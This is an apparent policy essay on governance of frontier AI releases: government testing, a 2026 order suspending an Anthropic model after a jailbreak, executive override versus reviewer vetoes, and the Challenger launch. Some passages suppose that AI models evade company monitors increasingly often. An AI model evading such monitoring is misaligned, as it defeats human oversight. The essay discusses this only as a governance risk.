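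The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

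The auditors cannot stop anything under these commitments. As Stan pointed out, the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits, so a company could keep releasing models during an audit. The companies also choose their own auditors. Financial auditors can't halt a company's business either, but listed companies must file audited accounts, so an auditor's refusal to sign causes immediate trouble with regulators and investors. The published commitments attach no such consequence to a bad safety audit. Its effect would depend on whether the board committee was willing to act on it and whether anyone outside the company saw it.

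### What government evaluators can do

The US government has its own safety reviewers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff ultimately answer to the commerce secretary and the president. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with CAISI or its predecessor since 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI examine powerful models before release, but its findings do not bind the developer.

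CAISI's position weakened soon afterwards. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, but spread the testing across several national security organisations, including the National Security Agency (NSA). Days later, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. If the report is right, this is the clearest known case of political superiors overriding a government evaluator. They could keep its findings from the public without having to dispute them.

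The order also said it was not meant to create a licensing requirement. In August the administration completed the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what happens if an evaluator finds a serious problem.

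The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, has a similar standing. It tests models with the developers' agreement, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a delay. No AI statute would let a minister block a model because of an alarming result. There is no well-documented case of a minister setting aside the institute's findings, but this is weak evidence that it has not happened, since the institute and the developer often keep the detailed results private.

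### The order against Fable 5

The best-documented government intervention concerns Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests.

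Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models.

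Just after five o'clock that evening, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version that lacked the same safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by ten o'clock.

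Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities. The White House adviser David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to cooperate and that the administration had acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes another official blaming the company's "recklessness". The Center for AI Safety saw some merit in the government's concern because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them would matter.

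The evidence doesn't establish that politicians overruled the government's own testers. The government has not published what its testers concluded before the launch. The NSA, which has many specialists, had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Some government reviewers may therefore have got the result they wanted. But Cabinet officials made the decision about a day after a chance remark on a phone call, and Anthropic objected that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

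The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then they had already affected OpenAI, which limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request and received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary "in name only", since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. That seems largely right, even if the legal basis is doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

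### Proposals for a public power to block

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but its June statement supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei was more specific in his November essay, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

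Under current rules, a developer can usually start using a model internally before outside evaluators have finished. Amodei's proposal would give evaluators at least two months before the model's most consequential use, compared with the 18 days SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Others want narrower powers or more checks on them. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. During the Fable dispute, CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner, who questioned whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic had motivated the order and called for a statutory system of testing and approval.

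OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about frontier AI should go through democratic processes. It proposes evaluations for severe risks, outside audits and a "procurement gate" that would affect what the federal government buys. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, and that the most important steps depend on prerequisites OpenAI left unstated. A power to block models would also depend on a prerequisite, because officials need a credible test before they can fail a model.

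Some object that any such power would protect the companies asking for it. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Large developers can afford assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones can. The security executive Danny Jenkins raised a different objection, telling Herrera and Nolan that American delays would help foreign rivals and do little to stop criminals.

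Choosing the standard for a recall is harder. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and has argued that a rule allowing a recall over one narrow jailbreak would halt essentially all new releases. But if the law required proof of serious harm, officials could act only after the harm had occurred. A workable rule would probably have to compare a model's abilities with what is already available, which would reopen the arguments about marginal risk.

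Political abuse is also a danger. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or who blocks one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family has invested. This danger is at least as strong an objection to the present arrangement as to a statute, since the government has already removed a model without a statute. A statute could require the government to give written technical reasons and let a court examine them.

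Even then, the government official who makes the final decision might not be a specialist. Congress could give the power to a cabinet secretary who hears CAISI's advice but may reject it, just as company leaders may overrule their own safety reviewers. It could instead give the power to an independent agency run by experts, although the White House recently extended its review of draft regulations to include independent agencies.

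## The case for letting accountable leaders decide

Nearly all the company rules and laws described so far give a generalist the final decision. That may reflect who writes the rules, but there is also a serious argument for it. Each specialist sees one kind of risk, so someone has to weigh the risks against one another and against the benefits of going ahead, and that person should be accountable for the result. Reviewers who can block releases without being accountable for the delays will block too many of them.

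Lawyers developed this argument most fully when defending White House review of regulations. Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, who both ran President Reagan's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which conducts these reviews, made it in *White House Review of Agency Rulemaking* (1986). Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, both future Supreme Court justices, later gave their own versions. DeMuth and Ginsburg were defending their old office, and Kagan had worked on policy in the Clinton White House, so all three had seen specialists' failings from the side that overrules them.

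### Specialists with narrow briefs

In a review of Breyer's book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Zubler (1994) retells its example of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. A further $9.3 million was spent to make the soil safe enough for a child to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70. But the site was a swamp where children were unlikely to eat soil, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 anyway. Breyer called this "tunnel vision", in which regulators pursue their own task so zealously that they lose sight of the overall costs and benefits.

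The waste is easier to see when comparing agencies. For each life saved, a federal rule on fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. According to Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001), an agency had no way to compare the risks it regulated with those other agencies regulated, and no interest in doing so.

Specialists who reduce a danger in their own field can also increase one in someone else's. One of Breyer's examples is a sewage rule meant to save one life every five years. It encouraged cities to burn the waste, which would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for every life saved. Similarly, cybersecurity reviewers at an AI developer might block a model's public release while the company keeps using it internally, where its ability to evade monitors is another team's concern.

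A narrow brief can also make reviewers too lenient. In the invented release, the break-even chance of failure was 1%. Suppose three specialists each find a 0.4% chance of an equally harmful failure in their own field. None objects, but the combined chance is almost 1.2%, so the release does more harm than good. Somebody has to add up the risks, and that person may be more cautious than any of the specialists.

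Leaders can also order precautions that a reviewer assigned to one launch cannot. After the Hugging Face breach and the first warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how new safeguards were guiding the pace of its model development. Kagan found the same flexibility in government, where Reagan used central control to hold back regulation and Clinton used it to push agencies to regulate more.

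This case is weakest in assuming that specialists are too cautious. DeMuth and Ginsburg wrote that everyone knows a government agency will "invariably wish to spend 'too much' on its goals". *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State* (Bagley and Revesz, 2006) found little support for this in political science or economics. An industry can capture an agency at least as easily as health campaigners can, and a central oversight office is open to the same pressures. Safety reviewers inside an AI developer work for the company that wants to launch, so they may well be biased towards release. OpenAI also asks its Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

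The group is also cross-functional, so it can assess the combined risks from several fields without the chief executive's help. It is less well placed to assess benefits.

### What a delay would lose

OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient by considering the model's abilities, the risks they create, the safeguards themselves, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The model's possible benefits are not on that list, although OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in the same framework that biological ability can lead to cures and cybersecurity ability can protect vulnerable systems. The executives are responsible for weighing those benefits. Anthropic likewise describes its policy as a way to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large".

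In the hypothetical release, a large enough extra benefit justifies going ahead even if the chance of failure is 2%, as the reviewers estimate. Suppose the model can also find software flaws so that owners can repair them before anyone attacks, and this defensive use has value *B*. The developer's gain is 1 and the expected loss is 2, so releasing the model is better than never releasing it if *B* is greater than 1. OpenAI's Astra has this kind of dual use, since many defenders would want a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

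However, reviewers usually want time to fix something and rarely ask a developer to withhold a model permanently. Suppose a month's work would cut the chance of failure from 2% to 0.5% and cost the developer 0.1 in lost business, and let *B* be 3. The table compares releasing now with waiting in two cases. In the first, the defensive value builds up evenly over a year. In the second, attackers are about to get a similar model, so two-thirds of the value lies in the first month.

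| | Release now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| Value spread evenly over a year | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 | 0.9 + 2.75 − 0.5 = 3.15 |
| Two-thirds of the value in the first month | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 | 0.9 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.4 |

Waiting reduces the expected loss by 1.5, offset by 0.1 plus any defensive value lost during the delay. Releasing now is right only if the delay would destroy more than 1.4 units of that value. The model's total benefit does not affect this choice, so a leader who cites all of it as a reason not to wait is overstating the case.

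The company may be able to give defenders the model during the extra month and delay only everyone else's access, which would lose very little. OpenAI counts limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, and its advisory group can propose different conditions for a release.

If reviewers do not count a launch's benefit, nobody checks the executives' estimate of it, *B*. Executives gain from a launch and can always describe a defensive use that sounds urgent, so someone with no stake in the launch should test that estimate as rigorously as the reviewers' estimate of *p*.

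Weighing also takes some understanding of the subject. In *Agency Autonomy and the Unitary Executive*, from a 1990 panel, Breyer asked whether OIRA's forty staff, mostly policy analysts, could supervise tens of thousands of regulators, and whether agencies would tell OIRA about their important decisions at all. He still thought considerable central coordination was desirable. A chief executive who reads a summary shortly before a launch has the same difficulty as OIRA's analysts.

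### Who answers for the decision

Kagan argues that specialists can estimate how likely a harm is but have "neither democratic warrant nor special competence" to decide how much risk is worth taking. A president has to win a national election, and the public blames the president when government fails. Kagan knew that this tie to the public is loose, since few voters choose a president for a view on drinking-water standards. But without the president, power passes to officials, permanent staff, interest groups and congressional committees, whose ties to the general public are weaker.

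The public does not elect chief executives, so the case for letting them decide has to rest on other kinds of accountability. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and a court or a legislature can question one. If five reviewers each hold a veto and a useful model is never released, it is hard to say who made the mistake. Breyer argued similarly that "clear lines of authority" in government give the public more power because people can see who is responsible.

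Breyer and Kagan disagreed about who should hold that authority. Breyer wanted a small central group of career civil servants who had worked in several agencies and were protected from political pressure. At his Supreme Court hearings in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist" for it. Kagan objected that such a group would be less accountable than the president's staff and might become as rigid as any other bureaucracy. A developer following Breyer's model would give the decision to a panel of people with experience of several kinds of risk. His arguments support weighing risks centrally, but they give little support to a chief executive who wants to overrule such a panel.

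Kagan also limited her argument, saying she saw "no good reason for a President to displace or ignore purely scientific determinations". In the original hypothetical release, leaders and reviewers agree about costs and benefits and differ only over whether the chance of failure is 0.5% or 2%. Her case for letting leaders decide is weakest here because the disagreement is about facts. Her case is much stronger if the leaders accept the 2% estimate and judge that the benefits justify the risk.

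In practice the boundary between findings and value judgements is blurred. Kagan favoured a strong role for the president when officials have to choose a level of protection despite scientific uncertainty, and most estimates of AI risk are very uncertain. A chief executive could use this reasoning to treat almost any finding as a value judgement. A fair test is whether the leader is willing to write down the reviewers' estimate and defend the release anyway.

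Secrecy weakens the accountability argument most. Kagan conceded that a president who controls agencies in secret can more easily favour narrow interests, so she preferred Clinton's public orders to Reagan's confidential ones. Wagner (2015), in *A Place for Agency Expertise*, described how OIRA suggests dozens of detailed changes to some science-heavy rules, including their technical explanations, usually without giving reasons and often without leaving a record. Sunstein (2013), who ran OIRA under President Obama, maintained that its changes reflect the views of experts at other agencies, but even if they do, the public cannot tell whose views prevailed.

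Hidden overrides at an AI developer would be just as hard to punish. Even a bad override will probably go unexposed if the disaster it risks is unlikely. If a leader overrides the reviewers on ten releases, each with an independent 2% chance of failure, there is an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) that nothing goes wrong. The leader would then seem to have been right to overrule reviewers who were too cautious.

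The accountable leader may also not be the one who makes the decision. Kagan admitted that by "the President" she often meant unelected White House advisers. OpenAI lets its chief executive delegate the final decision to someone the public may not know.

ACS's *Taming White House Review of Federal Agency Regulations* (2018) points out that every president since Reagan has kept and deepened central review, although critics call it slow and opaque. Defenders can take this as a sign, though a weak one, that any government needs someone at the centre to weigh competing aims. Presidents of both parties also have an obvious reason to keep a power they hold.

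### Too many vetoes

In 1980, before he ran OIRA, DeMuth wrote that regulators, "fearing above all a conspicuous disaster within their jurisdiction", insist on removing 95% of a risk when removing 90% would cost half as much. On those figures, each of the last five percentage points costs 18 times as much as each of the first 90. A safety reviewer with a veto could face similar incentives. Everyone will know if the reviewer approves a model that causes a catastrophe, but the people a safe model would have helped may never find out that the reviewer blocked it.

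Giving more reviewers a veto blocks more safe releases. Suppose five reviewers work independently and each wrongly vetoes 10% of safe releases. The chance that all five approve a safe release is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so together they block 41%. Ten such reviewers would block 65%.

Requiring two objections cuts the share of safe releases that the five reviewers block to about 8%, but it can also let through a danger that only one specialist can see. Suppose a virologist has a 90% chance of spotting a biological danger that the other four cannot see. Under the two-objection rule, the virologist's objection blocks the release only if at least one of the others objects by mistake.

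| Rule | Safe releases blocked | Dangerous releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 41% | 93% |
| Two objections are needed | 8% | 31% |

These figures support leaders less than they may seem to. In the hypothetical release, blocking a safe model forgoes 1 unit, while releasing one that is certain to fail loses 99 overall. With those stakes, letting a single reviewer block a release is the better of the two rules if more than about one release in 190 is dangerous. Real reviewers also read many of the same test results, so their mistakes tend to coincide, and they would probably block well under 41% of safe models. The company may also be able to release a wrongly blocked model a month later, losing a month rather than the whole product.

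The best argument for letting a leader decide is that a leader can weigh the reasons behind objections rather than just count them. One detailed warning from a virologist may justify stopping a release when three vague ones from other reviewers do not. Suppose any objection sends the decision to a leader, who approves three-quarters of the safe releases referred to them and a tenth of the dangerous ones. The company then blocks about 10% of all safe releases and 84% of all dangerous ones, a far better result than under the two-objection rule. OpenAI's refusal to let its advisory group "filibuster" serves a similar purpose, since a reviewer who merely delays a release gives the leader no reasons to weigh.

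This case depends on the leader's judgement. A leader under commercial pressure who approves half of the dangerous releases would stop only 47% of them. Delay costs a company money immediately, while a catastrophe is unlikely and would fall mostly on other people, so leaders have reasons to err towards release, the opposite of DeMuth's regulators. To assess a developer's leader, outsiders would need a record of what the reviewers advised, what the leader decided and what happened afterwards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to publish one.

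## The case for a binding specialist veto

Supporters of a veto doubt that better records of overrides would be enough. Leaders gain from a release and may bear only a small part of the harm if it goes wrong. They also decide from summaries. Some possible harms are permanent. Supporters therefore think the people who understand a danger best should be able to stop a release, and that nobody with a stake in the launch should be able to overrule them.

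### Leaders who accept the estimate and release anyway

In the invented release, a developer that bears only part of the damage may go ahead even if it accepts the reviewers' 2% estimate. Suppose it would bear 20% of the loss of 100, and the rest would fall on people who cannot make the company pay. Its own expected loss is then

0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.4,

which is less than its gain of 1. Releasing the model leaves the developer 0.6 better off and society as a whole 1 worse off.

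Releasing the model breaks even for society at a 1% chance of failure and for the developer at 5%. Between those figures, leaders who considered only the company's interest would release a model that does more harm than good. At 2%, they would hold it back only if they expected the company to bear at least half the loss.

Leaders may care about people outside the company, which would make the gap smaller. A veto fixes the problem only if the reviewer's incentives differ from the leaders'. A reviewer paid mostly in company shares also gains from the launch.

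Liability alone cannot fully correct the incentive, because a court cannot collect more than a company is worth, and nobody could collect anything after the worst outcomes that some developers' own staff fear. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate is personal and concerns AI in general, not any one release, but he is the kind of specialist who would hold a veto.

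### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A mistaken veto usually delays a release, while a mistaken release may do permanent damage. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if the leaders' lower estimate of the risk is right. Suppose the safeguards have a 0.5% chance of failing, and another month of testing would reveal for certain whether they will fail, at a loss of 0.1. The testing is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than 20 when the safeguards would have failed, since 0.5% of 20 is 0.1.

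- Releasing now is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- Waiting is worth 0.995 − 0.1 = 0.895, because the developer releases the model in the 99.5% of cases where it is safe and withholds it otherwise.

Now suppose the developer could spot a failure early and withdraw the model after only 5 units of damage. Releasing now would be worth 1 − 0.025 = 0.975, which is better than waiting. Releasing first and correcting mistakes later can therefore make sense if the developer can stop failures early. No real test is as good as the one in this example, so waiting would help less in practice.

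*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a single national AI project in which any staff member worried about an extreme and imminent risk could trigger an initial halt, but longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to see a convincing safety argument before training resumed. The board would take reversible decisions by simple majority, and potentially irreversible ones by a larger majority.

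### How a right to overrule affects what experts find out

A chief executive can ask for more detail if a summary seems too thin, but cannot get information that the specialists never gathered. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) showed how a superior's right to overrule an expert can lead the expert to gather less information.

In their model, a superior and an expert choose among several projects, and neither knows at first which are good. Each can investigate, which takes effort. *E* is the chance that the superior finds out, and *e* is the chance that the expert does. The expert gains *b* if their own favourite project goes ahead, but only a fraction of that, β*b*, if the superior's favourite does.

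Suppose first that the superior can overrule the expert. A superior who has found out picks their own favourite, so the expert's findings matter only when the superior has learned nothing, which has probability 1 − *E*. The expert keeps investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals

(1 − *E*)*b*.

Now suppose the superior cannot overrule. An expert who finds out always gets *b*. One who doesn't will go along with the superior's suggestion, if there is one, and get β*b* with probability *E*. The benefit of finding out is the difference:

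*b* − *E*β*b* = (1 − β*E*)*b*.

This is larger whenever β is less than 1, so an expert with the final say investigates more. For example, let *b* be 1, *E* be 0.5 and β be 0.4, and let the marginal cost of effort equal *e*. The expert's investigation then has a 50% chance of succeeding if the superior can overrule the expert, and an 80% chance if not.

By giving up control, the superior gets a better-informed expert. Suppose that, to the superior, their own favourite project is worth *B* and the expert's is worth α*B*. In the example, keeping control is worth (0.5 + 0.25α)*B* and giving it up is worth (0.1 + 0.8α)*B*. The superior should therefore give up control only if the expert's project is worth more than about 73% as much to them as their own. If the superior already has a 90% chance of finding out, the figure rises to about 91%.

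In the model, a superior has more reason to keep control when the decision matters a great deal to the superior, when the superior and the expert want very different things, when the expert can trust the superior to choose well, or when the superior already knows the subject. The superior has more reason to give up control over novel decisions in which he or she has little experience. Releasing a frontier AI system is both important to the chief executive and novel, so the model does not settle who should decide.

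The right to overrule can also discourage experts from sharing what they already know when their aims are far from their superior's, because sharing more makes it easier for the superior to investigate and then overrule them. When their aims are close, experts may share more with a superior who has the final say.

A superior can limit the damage from overruling by building a reputation for doing it only in important matters. This would not reassure safety reviewers much, since a major release is an important matter. Overworked or hurried superiors also tend to accept whatever the expert proposes, which gives the expert what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority". But their model assumes that a superior who knows nothing would rather do nothing than choose blindly, and a chief executive with an announced launch date may prefer to launch.

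The model differs from a safety veto in two ways. The expert gets the whole decision rather than only the power to block something, and the arrangement is judged by what is best for the superior rather than the public. A chief executive who expects the company to bear only a fifth of the harm may be better off keeping a power that the public would want the reviewers to have. The effect on effort also needs testing against real organisations, and OIRA's long record could provide evidence.

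### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the launch site would be well below freezing overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to seal. In a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

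One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had inspected the boosters from that earlier flight and found jet-black grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had leaked past the first one. NASA managers asked him to quantify his concern. He later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he couldn't, and knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness". His judgement came from handling the hardware, and it was of little use to a manager who wanted a number.

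George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch over the company's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. Thiokol's team then talked privately for about thirty minutes. According to Boisjoly, a senior vice president asked the head of engineering to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

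Hardy's statement had in effect given Thiokol a veto. But the veto belonged to the company, not its engineers, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers before the company could use it. The Commission concluded that the managers did so "to accommodate a major customer".

Thiokol's head of engineering testified that the company normally had to show NASA that the boosters were ready to fly. But that evening its engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. If the engineers had held a veto, their doubts would have been enough to stop the launch.

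The officials with final responsibility, the shuttle programme's manager and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, did not hear about the objection before the launch. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known of the temperature limit. Challenger therefore also supports a duty to pass objections to the top, which NASA's later rules on dissent were meant to ensure. Boisjoly did not ask for a veto, and he told the Commission that he respected management's right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide.

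The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found that the disagreement went well beyond the O-rings. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of a loss in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000 by management's estimate and 22% by the engineers'. A single accident cannot prove the engineers' estimate, but this one makes management's very hard to believe.

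### Vaughan's rival reading

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules before the Challenger launch, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading records in the National Archives. In her account, the launch was a mistake that engineers and managers had been moving toward together for years.

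O-rings had come back damaged from several earlier flights. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes how the booster team first treated each case as a sign of higher risk, then analysed the damage, found a local cause, fixed it and declared the risk acceptable. Because the damage varied and most flights had none, no single case seemed alarming enough to stop the programme. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

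Cost and schedule pressure discouraged the shuttle team from halting flights for long tests, and following every procedure reassured its members that their conclusions were sound. NASA had review panels to challenge those conclusions, but the shuttle had 60 million parts and the panels depended on what each team told them. Even executive summaries that conveyed the main points left out information.

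The same habits affected the final conference call. NASA expected numerical evidence, and Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts so hurriedly that some contradicted their own argument. All but one of the engineers ended the call expecting further damage to the seals but not a catastrophe. After the accident, two investigators charted temperature against seal damage across all the launches, which nobody had done on the night of the call, and found a clear link.

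Vaughan and the Commission agree that Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' recommendation, but disagree about how much that explains and whether managers at Marshall broke the rules by not reporting the dispute to their superiors. The Commission's account better explains why the advice changed within half an hour, while Vaughan's better explains why so many earlier flights had gone ahead with a seal that was not working as designed.

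A veto for Thiokol's engineers would probably have stopped the Challenger launch, but it would not have stopped the earlier launches, because the booster team, including its engineers, had approved them. Mulloy had imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it six times in a row without his superiors knowing. Delaying Challenger until a warmer day might only have postponed an accident, since hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

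Safety reviewers at an AI developer could develop similar habits. If each new model evades the company's monitors slightly more often than the last and nothing terrible happens, they may come to regard some evasion as normal and never use their veto. Vaughan's remedies include frequent visits by regulators who do not share the organisation's assumptions. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger.

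### Who would hold the veto?

Reviewers can be wrong, and under a true veto nobody in the organisation can overrule them. Thiokol's engineers were right that the cold made the Challenger launch dangerous, but their analysis had real errors, and on another night a similar analysis might have delayed a safe flight. Reviewers also have reasons to be too cautious, and the number of safe releases they block grows with the number of vetoes. Letting a halt expire unless someone more senior extends it would limit how long a mistaken veto could block a release, but the senior person would then make the final decision.

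A veto also gives executives more reason to pressure a reviewer whose advice they could otherwise ignore. Thiokol had the power to stop the Challenger launch, and NASA was its customer. According to the Online Ethics Center's account of Boisjoly's experience, Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching because it feared losing its position as NASA's only booster supplier. An outside evaluator with a veto over an AI release would be in a similar position if it relied on the developer for its next contract.

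Leaders who appoint the veto holder can also choose someone compliant. Suppose an independent-minded reviewer with no veto spots 90% of dangerous releases and persuades the chief executive to stop two-thirds of those, or 60% of the total. If the job came with a veto, the chief executive might appoint someone who would object to only half of dangerous releases, so the veto would stop fewer than advice alone. The value of a veto depends heavily on who appoints the holder and how easily they can replace them. Giving OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group a veto would change less than it seems, because the chief executive or a deputy appoints its members.

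Some economists doubt that a veto inside a company can bind its leaders. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. A public promise never to overrule reviewers would not bind leaders firmly either, since a company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

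Moving the veto outside the company makes it harder to take back. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier explain in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that a separate legal entity can bind a company by contract, whereas management can disband an internal board. They suggest letting members choose their own successors and barring anyone from removing a member over a substantive decision. A company can still easily bypass an outside board that has no binding power. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

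OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is partly independent in this sense. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Its leader, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and is only an observer on the company's board, but the other three members also sit on the company's board, according to Fortune (2025).

Schuett and his co-authors, however, expect few companies to accept a binding outside board, and they warn that outsiders may take longer to get information and to understand how the company works. An outside board would probably depend on summaries written by the company, much as NASA's senior officials depended on the booster team. One way around this is to let internal specialists halt a release but allow only an outside body to lift the halt. The specialists could then stop a release without having to convince anyone, and the outsiders would hear from them directly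 before allowing it.

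## The case for override on stated conditions

A less drastic reform would leave the last word with the chief executive but make it harder to use carelessly. Under this middle view, leaders may release a model against the reviewers' advice only if they meet four conditions:

- They put the decision in writing before the release.
- They give reasons that answer the reviewers' objection.
- One named person signs, not "the company" or a committee.
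- A copy goes to someone who can reverse the decision.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires all four conditions. Anthropic comes closest when its case rests on marginal risk, because the board and the Trust must then approve. OIRA has to disclose documents about its changes to draft rules, but no official has to sign a decision to overrule an agency's specialists.

### Why a signature can change the decision

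These conditions can affect what leaders do even if nobody ever reverses an override. Suppose a chief executive personally gains 1 unit, in pay and reputation, from launching on time and would lose 100 if blamed for a disaster. If the company keeps no record of who ignored the reviewers, the chief executive might have a one in ten chance of being blamed when a disaster happens. With the reviewers' 2% chance of failure, the expected personal loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2, which is less than the gain of 1, so launching looks attractive.

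With a signed override on file, the chief executive is certain to be blamed if harm occurs, and the expected loss rises to 2. A chief executive who privately accepts the 2% estimate will therefore hold the model back. One who honestly believes the chance is 0.5% expects a loss of only 0.5 and will still launch. The signature thus mainly deters leaders who don't believe the reasons they give. It does little about sincere overconfidence, which is why the fourth condition matters. It could also make leaders too cautious about a model that mostly benefits other people.

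Reviewers may also work harder if leaders must write down their reasons for overruling them. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, taking away the superior's right to overrule raised the expert's chance of success from 50% to 80%. If the trouble of writing reasons led a well-informed superior to overrule only half the time, that chance would be 65%.

### Ministerial directions in the United Kingdom

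The top official in a British government department, usually called the permanent secretary, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets out what happens when a minister wants to spend it in a way the official cannot defend.

1. The official tests the proposal against four standards: regularity (it is lawful and within budget), propriety (it meets the expected standards of public conduct), value for money, and feasibility.
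2. If the proposal fails one, the official looks for a change that would let it pass.
3. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and specify which standard the proposal fails.
4. Once the minister has signed, the official carries out the order "without further ado".
5. The official promptly sends the papers to two parliamentary committees, the state auditor and the Treasury, and publishes them unless the public interest requires confidentiality.
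6. If circumstances change, the official goes back to the minister to check that the direction still stands.

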